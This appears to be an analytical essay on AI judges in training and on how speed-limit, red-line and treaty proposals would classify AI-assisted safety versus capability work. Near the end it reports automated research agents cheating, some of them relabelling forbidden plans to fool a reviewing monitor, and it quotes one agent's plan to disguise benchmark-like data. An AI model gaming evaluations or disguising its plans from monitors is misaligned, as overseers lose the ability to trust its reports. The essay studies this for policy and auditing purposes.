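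Each agent reads a survey of earlier work, proposes a training method and writes the code. It trains a small open model on one GPU for about half an hour, sees the scores and tries again, for up to 48 hours. Three to five benchmarks measure each failure. On each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

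A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the other scores zero. An ordinary average would give it 1/3.

A program grades some benchmarks and a language model grades others. The grades determine which training method is kept, much as best-of-N selection picks an answer, with N at roughly 150. They don't adjust the small model's parameters. The methods are mostly familiar. Against power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, usually DPO. Across all ten failures, 74% of the methods built training data from the small model's own outputs, and the rules forbade copying a stronger model.

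For every failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method won on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the best of 150 noisy scores will be somewhat inflated.

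Chen and colleagues checked whether the training changed anything besides safety. They rejected any method that lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, school maths or instruction following so far that the whole 95% confidence interval fell below the original model's. Smaller losses and gains of any size passed, so the check rules out obvious damage but doesn't show that only safety changed. They acknowledge that their methods may also harm abilities they didn't measure.

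They also tried a setup closer to how Anthropic builds its own models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, which hadn't yet had most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet couldn't change the training method. It aimed to improve the model's score in Petri, an audit in which one language model stages difficult situations and another grades the model's behaviour. The researchers rejected data that made the model refuse more harmless requests or get better at noticing when it was being tested.

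In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is a large improvement from little data, but the score covers only ten known failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Little in this loop is specific to safety apart from the benchmarks. With maths benchmarks, the same agents could look for ways to make a model better at maths. That might well be easier than improving safety. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

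| Part of the machinery | Safety use | Capability use |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted true-or-false criteria | Rule-Based Rewards | Medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues |
| A judge chooses examples to imitate | Deliberative Alignment | Reasoning examples for DeepSeek-R1 |
| A judge's score is the reward | Deliberative Alignment | Proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2 |
| DPO on better and worse answers | Automated researchers' methods against power seeking | Checklists for following instructions |

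### When a fifth of the rubric is about safety

If a developer trains a medical assistant with rubrics that give 20% of their weight to safety and 80% to accuracy, completeness and clarity, is that safety training?

The weight is a poor guide, because under GRPO a criterion affects the update only when the responses in a group differ on it. Let $S$ be a response's safety score and $C$ its score on everything else, both between 0 and 1, so that the reward is $0.2S + 0.8C$. If the two vary independently within a group, safety accounts for this share of the variance in reward:

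$$\frac{(0.2\,\sigma_S)^2}{(0.2\,\sigma_S)^2 + (0.8\,\sigma_C)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations of the two scores.

| State of the policy | $\sigma_S$ | $\sigma_C$ | Safety's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and other scores vary equally | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Half the responses are unsafe, and other scores are close | 0.5 | 0.1 | 61% |
| Every response is safe | 0 | 0.3 | 0% |

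All three could happen in a single run. Early in training, half the answers about the father's head injury might fail to recommend an examination but otherwise be about equally good, so most of the update would concern safety. Once every answer recommends an examination, the same rubric trains the policy only on the rest of its medical advice.

The developer could instead calculate the weight at which safety accounts for half the variance in the reward. That weight is 50% if safety scores vary as much as the others and 75% if they vary only a third as much. It falls to 17% if half the responses are unsafe and the other scores are close together. A safety veto has no percentage weight. So there is no fixed percentage of the rubric above which a run counts as safety training.

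A large share wouldn't prove much, because a policy can meet many safety criteria with stock disclaimers. The developer could train a second policy without the safety criteria and compare the two, but this would double the training cost. Removing the criterion about the examination would also make the medical advice both worse and less safe, and the comparison couldn't separate those effects.

A more practical test is whether the developer would have done the training run without the safety criteria. If so, the run is capability training with some safety in it, whatever percentage of the criteria concern safety.

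### Rules about AI that improves AI

This classification matters once a rule depends on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He uses *recursive self-improvement* to mean using AI models to improve the next generation of models. The term covers everything from models that write code for filtering data to a future model that builds its successor alone.

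The proposed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", according to a passage reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, during which it won't apply a new frontier model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei may lengthen this period, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) adds that the new model can still be used for safety and security work in the meantime.

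The exemption depends on purpose, so a judge built on the new model could presumably start grading harmlessness at once but would have to wait 14 days to grade proofs. Neither of the quoted passages mentions judges or rewards, so it is unclear whether the exemption applies when one judge grades both, or when a safety rubric also improves the answers.

The rule might make little difference to judges in any case. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, note that research would continue with the best model already in use. A company could keep grading with an older judge, and Plesner and colleagues' comparison of cheap and expensive judges suggests it might not lose much. Using a published model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock estimate that waits of 14 days would delay superintelligence by 37 days in total. Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly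 inadequate and wants Anthropic to stop instead.

An older proposal, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting of scientists in Beijing, would not allow any AI system to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The restriction covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Kimi K2 grading its own eulogies would be allowed, since people set up the training. The automated alignment researchers are harder to classify. People designed and approved the experiment, but in the main experiments another instance of Claude approved the code for each method, and Sonnet 5 was working on a model more capable than itself. The statement doesn't specify whether approving the experiment is enough, or whether making a model less deceptive counts as improving it.

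The third proposal is a draft treaty to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), set out by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article VIII restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". The list of restricted research begins with "Improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that would significantly raise their capabilities or drastically cut the computation they need.

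Under this wording, grading answers with an existing judge wouldn't be restricted research, but inventing a much better way to train on a judge's verdicts could be, even if the inventor only wanted to make a model more harmless. The article expressly permits work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but doesn't mention safety training. A technical body would decide the unclear cases.

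The draft also prohibits post-training runs above $10^{23}$ operations, and counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Runs above $10^{22}$ operations may use only techniques on an approved list. These limits depend on the amount of computation and the technique, whatever the purpose of the run. The draft's definitions exclude prompting from the methods used to create frontier models, because it doesn't change a model's parameters. Writing instructions for a judge would therefore seem to be unrestricted until somebody trains a model on its verdicts.

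Scher and colleagues also discuss the hope that AI could do the alignment research itself, as Anthropic's agents have begun to do on a small scale. They say this might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

### Three judges under four tests

These proposals use different tests. A rule can depend on the developer's method, the developer's goal, what the training achieved, or how much of the work people did. The table shows how each test applies to three judges.

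| Test | Harmlessness judge in Constitutional AI | Proof judge in DeepSeekMath-V2 | Self-grading model of Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Its labels train a reward model, which trains the policy | Its scores train the policy | Its own grades select the pairs it trains on |
| Stated purpose | A less harmful assistant | Better proofs | Better answers to general requests, and better grading |
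| Measured effect | Less harm at a given level of helpfulness | A gold-medal result, with the judge's contribution unmeasured | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo up from 9.9% to 20.4%, with no gain in maths |
| Human share of the work | The 16 principles and all the helpfulness labels | Contest problems and early grades, but no labels in the last two rounds | Written answers, and rankings to check the grading examples |

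A rule based on method would cover all three cases, because in each one a language model's verdicts change a model's parameters. The rule would be easy to enforce, but it would also stop developers from using the method to make a model less harmful.

Going by stated purpose, only the harmlessness judge would be exempt. Anthropic's 14-day rule works in roughly this way.

A rule based on measured effect would probably restrict the proof judge, though a regulator would have to guess how much of that effect came from the judge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement by its effect, requiring a system to change itself "in ways that make it meaningfully more capable" and then use the improved version to make further improvements. The harmlessness judge stayed fixed, so it had no such loop. The self-grading model had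 one, because each round made it a better grader for the next, but the loop ran for only two rounds, so it was recursive self-improvement only to a small degree.

Judging training by its share of human labels gives the strangest results. A rule requiring human labels would have prohibited Anthropic's safety training in 2022 but allowed a developer to train a much more dangerous model on paid experts' verdicts. In their survey of training with less human supervision, Yang and colleagues caution that their ladder describes who does the recurring work and doesn't measure capability or alignment.

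### Can an auditor tell what a run is for?

People who favour exempting safety work can point out that judges' criteria are written down. An auditor can read a rubric and add up its weights, much as the Scale AI researchers did in their study of reward hacking.

Existing proposals could make such audits possible. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. The MIRI draft would let inspectors rerun a declared workload to check that the declaration was accurate. Inspectors with access to the judge could regrade a sample of responses under the declared criteria and check whether the rewards match those in the training log.

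Chen and colleagues already run a small version of this audit on their agents. Before training, each agent has to write a short paper describing its method and data, and can't change it after seeing the results. A language-model monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if they differ in any way that matters. An inspector could follow the same procedure.

The opposing view is that developers can easily relabel a purpose. Chen and colleagues count it as an alignment failure when a model answers confidently without signalling what it doesn't know. The developers of K2-Horizon rewarded admissions of ignorance as part of instruction following. Both want much the same behaviour, and an auditor who read only the criteria would have no grounds to restrict one and exempt the other. The same is true of training an agent to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions in text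 it reads), which makes the agent safer and also makes it something a company can sell for office work.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by the agents, and in eight of these the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan by relabelling it. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. One agent planned to build training data that resembled the sycophancy benchmark, and reasoned that "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. A description written for a reviewer is therefore weak evidence of purpose. An auditor does better with access to the code and the agent's reasoning, where the researchers found the cheating.

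Even an honest safety label covers only one training run, and a company can reuse an improved judge for any purpose. A judge that is very good at spotting subtle deception in an agent's work will probably also be good at spotting subtle errors. An exemption for the safety run does not stop the company from using that judge in its next capability run.

Reading the criteria seems worthwhile but not sufficient. It would expose a supposed safety run whose rubrics were all about proofs, but it can't separate the safety and capability parts of a criterion that serves both, and it doesn't show what happens to the judge afterwards. A rule with a safety exemption should therefore probably also require testing whether the model became more capable, on a much wider range of tasks than the three Chen and colleagues checked.

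Some would object that a judge applying human criteria isn't AI improving AI. On this view, the judge is a tool, like the program that runs a test suite, because the people who wrote the criteria decide what counts as better and the judge saves them from having to read the outputs. The researcher Ramana Kumar makes a similar distinction in the Future of Life Institute's *The Unavoidable Problem of Self Improvement in AI*. Kumar would not call ordinary machine learning true self-improvement, because the system can't fundamentally change its own design and needs people to supply new code and a new training algorithm for any dramatic advance.

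This fits the harmlessness judge well, and also the case where physicians wrote every criterion and Qwen3-32B only checked its own answers against them. It fits less well when the judge writes the criteria, as DeepSeek-GRM does, or revises them during training, as GPT-4.1 did for DR Tulu. It fits Anthropic's automated researchers even less well, because they wrote the training code themselves, something Kumar expected people to supply. People still chose the failures, the benchmarks and the limits on computation.

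Qwen3-32B became more capable by training on its own verdicts, even though physicians had decided what a good answer was. A rule meant to slow the growth of capabilities would have to count that gain, whether or not the judge is called a tool.
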